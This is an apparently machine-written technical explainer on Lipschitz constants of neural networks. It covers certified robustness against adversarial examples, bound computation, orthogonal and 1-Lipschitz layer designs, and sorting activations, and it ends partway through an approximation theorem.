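# Lipschitz constraints on neural networks and self-attention: what they guarantee and what they cost

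## What a Lipschitz constant measures and how it certifies a prediction

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the constant is 3, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3, wherever the input lies. The constant is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, who wrote down an early form of the condition in an 1864 study of Fourier series and later used it to show when a differential equation has exactly one solution (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026).

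In machine learning, the constant measures how sensitive a neural network is to changes in its input. A small, known constant guarantees that a small disturbance to the input, accidental or malicious, cannot change the output much. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) lists other uses, including steadier training of generative models and building invertible networks, which can recover an input from its output.

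A neural network is a chain of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of learned weights, adds a fixed vector (the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation, to each coordinate. The most common activation is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In a classifier, the last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction.

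### Adversarial examples and the first bounds

Interest in the Lipschitz constants of such networks dates from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues' 2013 paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and used a numerical optimiser to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. They named the altered images adversarial examples. They made AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, label a random selection of pictures "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

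Such changes very rarely arise at random. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The digits became barely readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Distortions of about 0.06, found by search, reduced its accuracy to zero. Testing a network on noisy inputs therefore reveals little about its worst case.

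To explain the fragility, Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight weight layers can amplify a change in its input. The limits ranged from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth. Their product is about 790,000, which guarantees only that a change of one unit in the image moves the logits by at most 790,000 units. They noted that a small limit would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist, because the true amplification may be much smaller.

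### The definition and its norms

A function f has Lipschitz bound L if

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

The smallest L that satisfies this is the Lipschitz constant, and any larger number is a valid but looser bound. Nobody can compute the constants of large networks, so nearly every published figure is a bound. Some functions have no finite constant. The exponential function grows steeper without limit, and the square root of |x| is infinitely steep at zero. Every feedforward network built from standard linear layers and activations has a finite constant, but the standard attention layer of a transformer does not.

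The bars ‖·‖ stand for a norm, a way of measuring the length of a vector, and the constant depends on the norm. Most of the literature uses the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares. The main alternative is the maximum norm, the absolute value of the largest coordinate by size. Brightening all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.01 is a change of 0.01 in the maximum norm and 0.28 in the Euclidean norm. The function x₁ + x₂ has constant √2 in the Euclidean norm and 2 in the maximum norm. A Euclidean bound L converts into a maximum-norm bound, but this can multiply it by the square root of the number of inputs, which is 28 for MNIST. A bound that is small enough to be useful for changes measured in one norm may therefore be too large to be useful for changes measured in the other.

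For a differentiable function there is a second way to write the constant. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Near x the function behaves like multiplication by J(x), so the most it can stretch a tiny step there is the operator norm ‖J(x)‖, the largest factor by which the matrix lengthens any vector. Adding up tiny steps along the straight line from x to y gives

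L = sup ‖J(x)‖ over all inputs x,

where "sup" means the largest value, or the limit of the values if the function never attains it. ReLU has a kink at zero, where it has no derivative. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, cite the theorem that deals with this: a Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere, and the formula holds if one leaves out the exceptional points.

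The local Lipschitz constant at an input x is ‖J(x)‖, and the global constant is the largest local one. A local constant at one point does not bound the slope nearby. For example, the function ReLU(100(x − 0.01)) is flat at x = 0 but has slope 100 for x > 0.01. A proof that covers a ball around an input therefore requires the largest local constant in that ball, and some authors reserve the term "local Lipschitz constant" for that larger quantity.

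### Layers and the product bound

In the Euclidean norm, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix W, also called the spectral norm. The bias cancels when two outputs are subtracted, leaving ‖W(x − y)‖, and the largest singular value is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. Software finds it by power iteration, which starts with a random vector, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length one, and repeats until the growth factor settles. A convolution, the standard layer of image networks, is also a linear map, but its matrix is usually too large to write down, so Scaman and Virmaux run the same iteration through automatic differentiation, which requires only the layer's code. ReLU and most other common activations have constant 1, as does max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each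 small patch.

Constants multiply when functions follow one another. If f has constant L₁ and g has constant L₂, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ L₂ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L₂L₁ ‖x − y‖.

If every activation function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the product of the spectral norms of all the weight matrices is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. The constant of a sum of functions is at most the sum of their constants, so a residual connection, which outputs x + g(x), has a constant of at most 1 plus that of g.

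The product is cheap, and it can be badly wrong. Consider the absolute value function, written as a network with two hidden units:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The absolute value never increases the distance between two inputs, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. In a two-layer ReLU network that computes it, the first weight matrix is the column (1, −1) and the second is the row (1, 1). Each has spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2. Twenty of these blocks in sequence still compute the absolute value, so the constant remains 1, but the product bound grows to 2²⁰, or about a million.

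The factor of 2 arises because the bound treats both hidden units as active at once, although one is always off. Reweighting the units does not remove it. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, prove for the maximum norm that no ReLU network of any depth can represent |x| with a product bound below 2. They add the total amount by which a function's slope changes along a line to the absolute values of the slope at the two far ends, and show that this sum is at most twice the product bound. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, so the sum is 4 and the bound is at least 2. A sine wave also has Lipschitz constant 1, but its slope oscillates forever, so no finite product bound is enough to approximate it arbitrarily well along the whole line. Training that penalises the product bound therefore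 penalises changes in slope as well as steepness.

Deeper networks add another source of slack. The product is exact only if, at every layer, the direction that the layer stretches most comes out aligned with the direction that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux calculate that, for wide layers with random directions and one dominant singular value each, the product overestimates the true constant by a factor of about π for each activation layer in between. They also trained ReLU networks on a problem with two input dimensions, where a fine grid search closely approximates the true constant. They compared this value with the product bound and with SeqLip, their own method, which improves on the product by treating consecutive layers in pairs.

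| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip bound | Estimate by grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17 |

At ten layers the product bound was more than a thousand times too high. Grid search is impossible on image networks, so the true constant is known only to lie within a wide interval. In *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zou, Balan and Singh (2018) obtained an upper bound of 2,510 for a trained AlexNet and 9.67 × 10¹² for GoogleNet, a deeper classifier. The largest stretch they found by sampling inputs was 0.007 for AlexNet and 0.048 for GoogleNet, but these are only lower bounds because sampling can miss the steepest places. Scaman and Virmaux got a product bound of 36 million for AlexNet with different weights, but did not determine how far it was above the true constant.

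### The margin certificate

A Lipschitz bound becomes a statement about predictions through the margin, the gap between the largest logit and the next largest. Let F be the map from inputs to logits, L a Lipschitz bound for F in the Euclidean norm, y the class predicted at input x, and M the margin there. Then the prediction is the same at x + δ for every perturbation δ with

‖δ‖ < M / (√2 L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) state this result in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, and the proof is short. For any rival class j, the gap F_y − F_j is the inner product of the logit vector with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That second vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the gap changes by at most √2 times the distance the logit vector moves. That distance is at most L‖δ‖. The gap at x + δ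 is therefore at least M − √2 L‖δ‖, which is positive whenever ‖δ‖ is below the certified radius. Since this holds for every rival, class y still has the largest logit.

The √2 has a geometrical meaning, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) use in their proof in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. The smallest change to the logits that overturns a prediction lowers the winning logit by M/2 and raises the runner-up by M/2, which has Euclidean length M/√2. If perturbations and logits are measured in the maximum norm, the same change has length M/2, so the factor becomes 2.

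Suppose a digit classifier has a margin of 1.2 on some image. The next table gives the certified radius for three values of L. The last column converts each radius into the largest equal change to all 784 pixels, in grey levels on a 0-to-255 scale.

| L | Certified radius | Equal change per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 7.7 grey levels |
| 4 | 0.21 | 1.9 grey levels |
| 64 | 0.013 | 0.12 grey levels |

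With L = 64, the guarantee no longer covers changing every pixel by one grey level. With AlexNet's L of 790,000, the certified radius would be about a millionth of a unit.

The certified radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz bound L. Multiplying all logits by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten, so the radius doesn't change. A large margin in an ordinary network is therefore not evidence of robustness, because the margin may also shrink quickly as the input changes. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, picture the gap F_y − F_j near x as lying within a double cone whose sides have slopes of plus and minus the gap's Lipschitz constant. The prediction is safe up to the distance at which the lower side of the cone reaches zero. A constant that holds only near x gives a narrower range of slopes and therefore a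 larger radius.

Tsuzuku and colleagues give a sharper version that takes almost no extra computation. If the last layer is linear with rows w₁, w₂ and so on, one can compute a Lipschitz bound L′ for the layers before it and replace √2 L with L′‖w_y − w_j‖ for each rival class j. This bound is smaller for classes with similar rows, whose logits rise and fall together.

The certificate does not force the radii to be small. Huster and colleagues measured how far each image lies from the nearest image of another class. The Euclidean distance is at least 4.06 for 95% of MNIST digits and at least 4.58 for 95% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They prove that some function classifies all those images correctly with a certified radius of half that distance, which is above 2 for both datasets. They concede that the function they construct memorises the data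 and would probably do badly on new images. But when they trained networks on MNIST with a penalty on the product bound, the certified radii grew for a while and then stopped growing as clean accuracy fell. This happened on the training images as much as on the test images, which suggests that the networks were too restricted to fit the data. Huster and colleagues attribute the restriction to the product bound.

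### What the guarantee covers

A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. If a classifier labels a cat as a dog with a wide margin, the certificate guarantees that it will also label every nearby image as a dog, as Brau and colleagues stress. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input has an unlimited certified radius but is useless. The usual measure of success, certified robust accuracy, therefore counts a test image only if the classifier labels it correctly and the certificate extends to at least a stated distance ε.

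This measure underestimates true robustness, because an image without a certificate may still be safe. The bound on L may be loose, or the network may be steep only far from that image. If the bound is valid, every image with a certificate is safe.

The guarantee also holds only for changes that are small in the chosen norm. Szegedy and colleagues observed that views of the same object from different angles are far apart in pixel space, although they share a label. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels usually produces a large change in the Euclidean norm too, so a radius of 0.85 does not guarantee that the classifier will label the shifted photograph correctly.

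### Computing tighter bounds

Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much a loose bound on L shrinks the certified radius, using a small image classifier trained in the ordinary way. The bound was about 39.9 times the largest gradient they could find anywhere. Using the largest gradient near each image instead would have increased the radius by a further factor of only 1.13, and the resulting radius would still have been 1.82 times smaller than the smallest known adversarial perturbation. Both gradient figures come from a search, so they may be too low. Even so, the certified radius was about 80 times smaller than that perturbation, and nearly all of the shortfall came from the calculation of the bound, with very little from using one constant for the whole input space.

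Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. The difficulty is that the Jacobian depends on which hidden units are on at a given input. It equals W₂ diag(s) W₁, where s is a list with a one for each unit that is on and a zero for each that is off. For the absolute value network, the possible patterns give slopes of 1 and −1, so the constant is 1. A network with 100 hidden units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰, and finding the one that gives the Jacobian with the largest norm is as hard as maximising a convex quadratic function over the corners of a cube, which was already known to be NP-hard.

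*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) describes LipMIP, a program that computes the exact constant for small networks. The paper reports that reasonable upper bounds can take far less computation. As network width increased in its tests, the exact constant rose only slightly, while the errors of the faster estimators kept growing.

LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, is a compromise between the exact answer and the product. Take two inputs that differ by Δx. Let Δvᵢ be the resulting difference in what enters hidden unit i, Δaᵢ the difference in what leaves it, and Δf the difference in the output. The slope of ReLU between any two points is at least 0 and at most 1, so Δaᵢ lies between 0 and Δvᵢ, and the product Δaᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δaᵢ) is never negative. LipSDP discards everything else about the activation. It looks for non-negative multipliers λᵢ and the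 smallest number ρ such that

‖Δf‖² + 2 Σ λᵢ Δaᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δaᵢ) ≤ ρ ‖Δx‖²

for every conceivable Δx and Δa. Since the sum cannot be negative in the real network, it follows that ‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², and √ρ is a Lipschitz bound. Both sides are quadratic, so the requirement amounts to a condition on the eigenvalues of a matrix. Minimising ρ under such a condition is a semidefinite programme, a type of convex problem for which reliable solvers exist.

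For the absolute value, the two hidden units receive Δx and −Δx, and the output difference is Δa₁ + Δa₂. With both multipliers set to 1, the left-hand side simplifies to (Δx)² − (Δx − Δa₁ + Δa₂)², which is never more than (Δx)². So ρ = 1, and LipSDP returns the exact constant, whereas the product bound gave 2. Applied block by block to the chain of twenty, LipSDP gives 1 instead of a million.

Computation time grows quickly with network size. Fazlyab and colleagues needed 5 seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 500 units and 735 seconds for one with 3,000. They handled 50,000 units in 500 layers in about 12 minutes, but only by splitting the network into five-layer pieces and multiplying the results, which reintroduces the looseness of the product bound at every split. A coarser variant with one multiplier per layer took about 4 minutes on the same network. They also proposed a finer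 variant with a multiplier for every pair of units. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) reports that later work found counterexamples to this finer variant, and it uses one multiplier per unit instead. The paper also states that computation for the semidefinite step in its training method grows with the cube of the number of activations. The condition is convex only while the weights stay fixed, which makes it awkward to use during training.

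Bounds that hold only near one input can be computed for larger networks. In *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, Avant and Morgansen (2021) leave out of the calculation any units that stay at zero near a given input. Their local bounds for AlexNet and for VGG-16, a larger image classifier, were tighter than the global ones. The calculation must be repeated for every input.

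A better estimate of a network's Lipschitz constant can only show robustness that the network already has. Ordinary training does nothing to keep the constant low relative to the margins, and if the network is steep, even a precise constant certifies only a tiny radius. Most work on certification therefore now limits the constant from the start, usually by keeping each layer's constant at or below one, and trains the network for large margins.

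### Other defences against adversarial examples

Lipschitz bounds compete with three other approaches, which Brau and colleagues compare.

Adversarial training searches for a damaging perturbation of each training image and trains the network to classify the perturbed image correctly. It improves robustness in practice but does not guarantee it, because the search may miss the worst perturbation. The search also adds computation to every training step. Adversarial training tends to make the network's output change less as its input changes, and Fazlyab and colleagues found lower Lipschitz bounds in MNIST classifiers trained this way.

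Formal verification translates the network and the allowed perturbations into a system of constraints, and a solver then checks whether any perturbation changes the prediction. A complete verifier can always determine this for a given input, but the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Faster verifiers solve a relaxed version of the problem and are sometimes inconclusive, and they are still too slow for real-time use.

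Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each and takes a majority vote. The vote's certified radius grows with the size of the majority, and the method works with any network. However, the guarantee holds only with a stated probability, and each prediction requires many runs of the network, with more needed for higher confidence.

If a network has a known Lipschitz bound, a single forward pass is enough to give a certificate that holds with certainty, because the margin can be computed directly from the logits. The constraint makes training harder, since the network has to fit the data while keeping its slope under the limit.

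## Feedforward networks built from layers with constant at most one

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most one, so does the network, which is then called 1-Lipschitz. The choice of one is a convention, since multiplying the output by K gives a network with constant at most K. The common activations already meet the limit, so most of the work goes into constraining the weight matrices. Brau and colleagues sort the methods by whether the constraint enters through the loss that training minimises, the formula that produces the weights, or the rule that updates them.

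A weight matrix meets the limit if its largest singular value is at most one. Most methods go further and aim for orthogonal matrices, whose singular values all equal one.

### A penalty in the loss

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, proposed an early method of this kind. For each weight matrix W they add to the training loss the penalty

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix and the norm here is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For a square matrix, the penalty is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. A gradient step on the penalty alone replaces W with

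W + ηW(I − WᵀW),

where η is 2β times the learning rate. This changes each singular value σ to σ + ησ(1 − σ²) and leaves the singular directions as they were. For small η, values below one rise and values above one fall.

With η = ½, the step is the same as one step of an algorithm that Björck and Bowie published in 1971 for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. A singular value that starts at 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999 over four steps. The algorithm can fail if the singular values start out large. For example, 3 becomes −9 after one step and then diverges. Users therefore rescale the matrix first so that no singular value exceeds one.

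Parseval networks apply only one small correction after each training step, because running the algorithm to convergence would take many matrix products each time. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) gives 0.0003 as a common value of η. At that setting, fifty corrections raise a singular value of 0.5 only to 0.506. If the classification loss pushes a singular value up by 0.001 per step, the correction cancels that push only when the singular value reaches about 1.7, and ten such layers could amplify a signal about 200 times.

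The penalty therefore gives no strict guarantee. Cisse and colleagues reported that their networks matched the best accuracy on ordinary images and did notably better on adversarial examples. Anil and colleagues also saw a useful regularising effect on MNIST, although the weight matrices could be far from orthogonal. Certifying such a network still requires computing the actual spectral norms after training.

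### Dividing by the spectral norm

A layer can satisfy a strict bound if it computes its weights from the trained parameters instead of using those parameters directly. Training adjusts an unconstrained matrix θ, and the layer applies W = Φ(θ), where Φ is a fixed formula whose result always has spectral norm at most one. Automatic differentiation propagates the gradient back through Φ to θ. Computing Φ(θ) adds computation to every training step, but after training, a dense layer can store the result and run as fast as an ordinary one.

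The simplest formula is spectral normalisation, Φ(θ) = θ/‖θ‖, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018 for generative adversarial networks. Power iteration estimates the norm with little computation, but it approaches the true value from below. If it stops when each estimate is 1% too low, a ten-layer network can have a constant of about 1.1, and a certificate computed with a constant of 1 then overstates the radius. Brau and colleagues suggest Gram iteration as a remedy because it approaches the norm from above.

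Spectral normalisation can also weaken the signal. Consider the matrix

W = [1.25 0.75; 0.75 1.25],

where the semicolon separates the rows. It doubles vectors along (1, 1) and halves vectors along (1, −1), so its singular values are 2 and 0.5. Spectral normalisation divides the matrix by 2, which gives singular values of 1 and 0.25. The nearest orthogonal matrix happens to be the identity, with singular values of 1 and 1. The next table shows what happens to the input (1, 0) in ten identical layers, ignoring activations.

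| Layer | Singular values | Output after ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| Original W | 2 and 0.5 | (512, 512), rounded |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 and 0.25 | (0.5000005, 0.4999995) |
| Orthogonalisation | 1 and 1 | (1, 0) |

The last two networks both have a Lipschitz constant of exactly one. But the spectrally normalised one shrinks the difference between the two coordinates by a factor of about a million, so its later layers receive almost the same values for the input (1, 0) as for (0, 1). Gradients shrink by the same factor on the way back, so the early layers get almost no training signal about that difference.

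Real layers rarely share their singular directions. If a random rotation separates each pair of layers in the example, each layer shrinks the signal to about 0.625 of its length (geometric mean), whatever its direction. After ten layers, about 0.9% of the length remains. The product bound is still 1, so a certificate based on it is about a hundred times too small. Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss because their product is also orthogonal, so the product bound is exact for the linear part of the network.

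Spectral normalisation allows all of a weight matrix's singular values to equal one, but Anil and colleagues found that training rarely produces such a matrix. They compared spectral normalisation with orthogonal weights by training small networks to maximise the difference between their average outputs on real and generated images. The largest difference any 1-Lipschitz function can achieve is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of images, so a higher result means the network is closer to that limit. On MNIST, ReLU networks reached 0.95 with spectral normalisation and 1.40 with orthogonal weights.

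### Formulas for orthogonal weights

Anil and colleagues obtain orthogonal weights by rescaling the matrix, running the Björck algorithm on it inside the forward pass, and differentiating through the algorithm. They use two or three iterations during training and 15 or more at the end. In the example above, the weaker singular value starts at 0.25 after rescaling and reaches 0.72 after three iterations and 0.9996 after six. It never exceeds one, so stopping early leaves the matrix less orthogonal but does not break the bound. Each iteration multiplies whole matrices, which took about 0.02 seconds for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix in their tests.

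Other methods use a closed formula or a series. In the table, A stands for θ − θᵀ, so Aᵀ = −A.

| Method | Weight matrix W | Main extra work in training |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | Inverting a full-sized matrix |
| Matrix exponential (SOC) | I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + … | Repeated multiplication by A |
| Block reflector (BRO) | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | Inverting a small matrix |
| Almost-orthogonal (AOL) | θD, with D diagonal and Dᵢᵢ = (Σⱼ \|θᵀθ\|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2) | One product, θᵀθ |

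The matrix exp(A) is orthogonal because its transpose, exp(−A), is its inverse. The Cayley formula also gives an orthogonal matrix, because transposing it swaps I − A and I + A, which produces the inverse. For a 2 × 2 matrix whose off-diagonal entries are a and −a, the exponential gives a rotation by angle a, and the Cayley formula gives a rotation by 2 arctan(a). Neither can produce a reflection, such as the matrix that swaps two coordinates.

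The block reflector I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ equals the coordinate swap when θ is the single column (1, −1). The matrix θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ projects a vector onto the span of θ's columns. Subtracting twice the projection from the vector reverses the part in that span and preserves the vector's length. θ must have fewer columns than rows, because a square invertible θ always gives −I.

AOL requires less computation and allows singular values below one. The diagonal matrix D rescales each column of θ according to the column's length and its overlap with the other columns. The proof that the spectral norm ‖θD‖ is at most one uses the standard fact that a symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. D is defined so that D⁻² − θᵀθ meets this condition, which implies the bound.

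AOL gives an exactly orthogonal matrix if the columns are already perpendicular. For example, it turns the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0.5 into the identity. For the matrix W in the earlier example, whose columns overlap heavily, it divides by 2 and does no better than spectral normalisation. Prach and Lampert (2022) found in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* that training nevertheless leads to weight matrices close to orthogonal.

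### Residual layers

The general bound for a residual layer x + g(x) is above one, which seems to rule out residual connections in a 1-Lipschitz network. The convex potential layer (CPL) of Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, avoids the problem by subtracting a carefully chosen term:

f(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀσ(Wx + b),

where σ is ReLU or another activation whose slope lies between 0 and 1. The Jacobian is I − (2/‖W‖²)WᵀSW, where S is a diagonal matrix of those slopes. The eigenvalues of WᵀSW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so those of the Jacobian lie between 1 and −1. The Jacobian is symmetric, so its spectral norm is at most one. The layer can also be read as one step of gradient descent on a convex function, which explains its name.

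Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, combined this design with the AOL bound. Their SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) is

f(x) = x − 2WᵀT⁻¹σ(Wx + b),

where T is diagonal with Tᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |WWᵀ|ᵢⱼ qᵢ/qⱼ, and the positive numbers qᵢ are trained along with the weights. Dividing each hidden unit by its own Tᵢᵢ removes the need for power iteration and lets the layer scale its units separately.

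CPL and SLL layers both multiply by W and then by its transpose, so they take about twice the compute of an ordinary layer in both training and inference. CPL also runs a power iteration during training, which takes little compute, and SLL also computes the product WWᵀ.

### Why convolutions are harder

A convolution slides a small kernel of weights over the image. With 64 channels and a 3 × 3 kernel, it has 36,864 weights. The matrix that applies this convolution to a 32 × 32 image has more than four billion entries, with the same weights repeated for every position. Orthogonalising that matrix directly would take too much computation, and the result would generally no longer be a convolution with a small kernel.

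A convolution can have a Lipschitz constant above one even if its kernel, treated as a small dense matrix, has norm one, because the patches it reads overlap. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (0.6, 0.8) has Euclidean norm one but multiplies a constant signal by 1.4. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove in *LipNeXt* that a single-channel convolution on an image with wrapped edges is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves all distances, only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign, so useful orthogonal convolutions have to mix channels.

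Some methods constrain the kernel itself. AOL extends to convolutions because the entries of the large matrix product can be written explicitly in terms of the kernel. BCOP, an earlier design by Li and colleagues, builds a k × k kernel from 2k − 1 small orthogonal matrices in a way that guarantees the convolution is orthogonal. Both produce an ordinary kernel that the network can store after training.

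SOC replaces powers of A in the exponential series with repeated convolutions. The layer convolves the input again for every term instead of forming a combined kernel, which would grow wider with each term. The original implementation rescales the kernel to spectral norm one and uses five terms in training and twelve at inference. Truncating the series causes an error of at most about 1% in training and a few parts in a billion at inference. Because SOC still repeats the convolutions at inference, it remains slower than an ordinary layer.

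The other method uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. If the edges wrap around, a convolution acts on each frequency separately, multiplying its c channel values by a c × c matrix of complex numbers. The transform preserves lengths, so the convolution is 1-Lipschitz exactly when each matrix has spectral norm at most one. With one channel, for example, the kernel (0.6, 0.8) multiplies the lowest frequency by a number of absolute value 1.4 and the highest by one of absolute value 0.2. Dividing the multiplier at each frequency by its absolute value makes the convolution orthogonal.

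Cayley layers, BRO and a method called LOT apply their matrix formulas at every frequency in this way. LOT uses θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2), which it computes with ten steps of Newton's method. An s × s image has s² frequencies, so the layer must process s² matrices at every training step. The adjusted kernel generally spreads over the whole image, so the network works with the frequencies directly and must compute a Fourier transform and its inverse at inference too.

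### Constraining the optimiser

The remaining option uses a plain matrix W as the weights, starts it at an orthogonal matrix, and changes the update rule so that it stays orthogonal. An ordinary gradient step would not do this. The method first removes the part of the gradient G that would change lengths, leaving

g = G − W(WᵀG + GᵀW)/2.

This projected gradient is tangent to the set of orthogonal matrices, but the set is curved, so a straight step leaves it. In two dimensions the rotations form a circle, and a step of 0.03 along the tangent lengthens every vector by a factor of 1.00045. After a thousand such steps, the layer would stretch vectors by 57%.

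A second operation, called a retraction, therefore returns the step to the set. One retraction replaces W with W exp(−αWᵀg), where α is the learning rate. The exponential is orthogonal because WᵀG − GᵀW is the negative of its own transpose, so its product with W is also orthogonal. The Cayley formula can replace the exponential. Another retraction takes the ordinary gradient step and then finds the nearest orthogonal matrix.

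Hu and colleagues use the exponential but truncate its series, since the learning rates of large networks make each step small. For the smallest steps they keep only I + A + A²/2, where A is now the exponent. In the two-dimensional example, a thousand such steps stretch vectors by about 0.01%. They remove the accumulated error once per pass through the training data by resetting every singular value to one. Each update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications.

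At inference, the layer is an ordinary matrix with no added overhead. However, Brau and colleagues know of no retraction that acts directly on a convolution kernel and keeps the convolution 1-Lipschitz. LipNeXt, an image classifier by Hu and colleagues, instead shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices.

### Why ReLU wastes the allowance

Orthogonal weights preserve the length of a signal, but ReLU then sets part of it to zero. In the two-unit network for |x|, dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm of √2 satisfies the constraint, but the network then computes ½|x|. The slope is halved because the signal splits between two units and only one is active at a time.

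A wider or deeper network can reduce this loss but cannot remove it. Anil and colleagues prove that a network with scalar output computes a linear function if every weight matrix has spectral norm at most one, each activation acts on a single unit with slope between 0 and 1, and the gradient of the output has length one almost everywhere.

The argument works backwards from the output. The gradient is a product of factors with norm at most one, so it can have norm one only if every factor does. The last weight row must therefore have length one, and must keep that length when each entry is multiplied by the slope of its hidden unit. This requires every unit with a non-zero weight to have slope one, so the last activation acts as a linear function and the last two layers merge into one. Repeating the argument reduces the whole network to a linear function. The absolute value has slope 1 or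 −1 everywhere except at zero but is not linear, so no such network can represent it.

The same trade-off appeared when Anil and colleagues trained digit classifiers with Lipschitz constants capped at 10. The largest slope they observed in the ReLU network was closer to 8. Under tight limits, up to about 10% of its units were active on every training image, so those units acted linearly on the training set.

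GroupSort is a replacement activation that divides the units into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the length of the signal and of the gradient. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and turns (x, y) into (max(x, y), min(x, y)). A network with MaxMin can represent |x| exactly. The first layer maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2), MaxMin puts the larger value first, and the last layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2. Both weight vectors have length one. With dedicated GPU code, the activation can be as fast as ReLU.

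Anil and colleagues measured the benefit of activations that sort their inputs, using pairs of distributions whose Wasserstein distance is 1. The best function for separating each pair is a cone with slope one, so a network scores 1 only if it reproduces the cone. One sorting activation, FullSort, sorts a whole layer at once. Maxout, an older activation, keeps only the largest value in each group.

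| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Maxout | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In their test on MNIST images, switching from ReLU to MaxMin raised the estimated distance from 1.40 to 2.16 with orthogonal weights, but only from 0.95 to 1.36 with spectral normalisation. The network can reach the largest Lipschitz constant it is allowed only if both the activation and the weights preserve length.

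MaxMin became the usual activation in 1-Lipschitz networks, but it may not be the best one. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) proposes an activation whose graph resembles the letter N. The paper also observes that 1-Lipschitz networks generally have more trouble fitting their training data than generalising from it.

### Which functions these networks can represent

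A 1-Lipschitz network cannot approximate a steeper function. Whether it can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function depends on the architecture. Standard approximation theorems do not settle this, because their constructions use large weights.

Anil and colleagues answer the question with a restricted version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result on approximating continuous functions. Take a family of 1-Lipschitz functions with a single output, defined on a closed and bounded set. The family can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on that set to any accuracy if it meets two conditions:

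- Whenever it contains two functions, it also contains their pointwise maximum and minimum.
- For any two points x and y and any values a and b with |a − b| ≤ ‖x − y‖, it contains a function that equals a at x and b at y.

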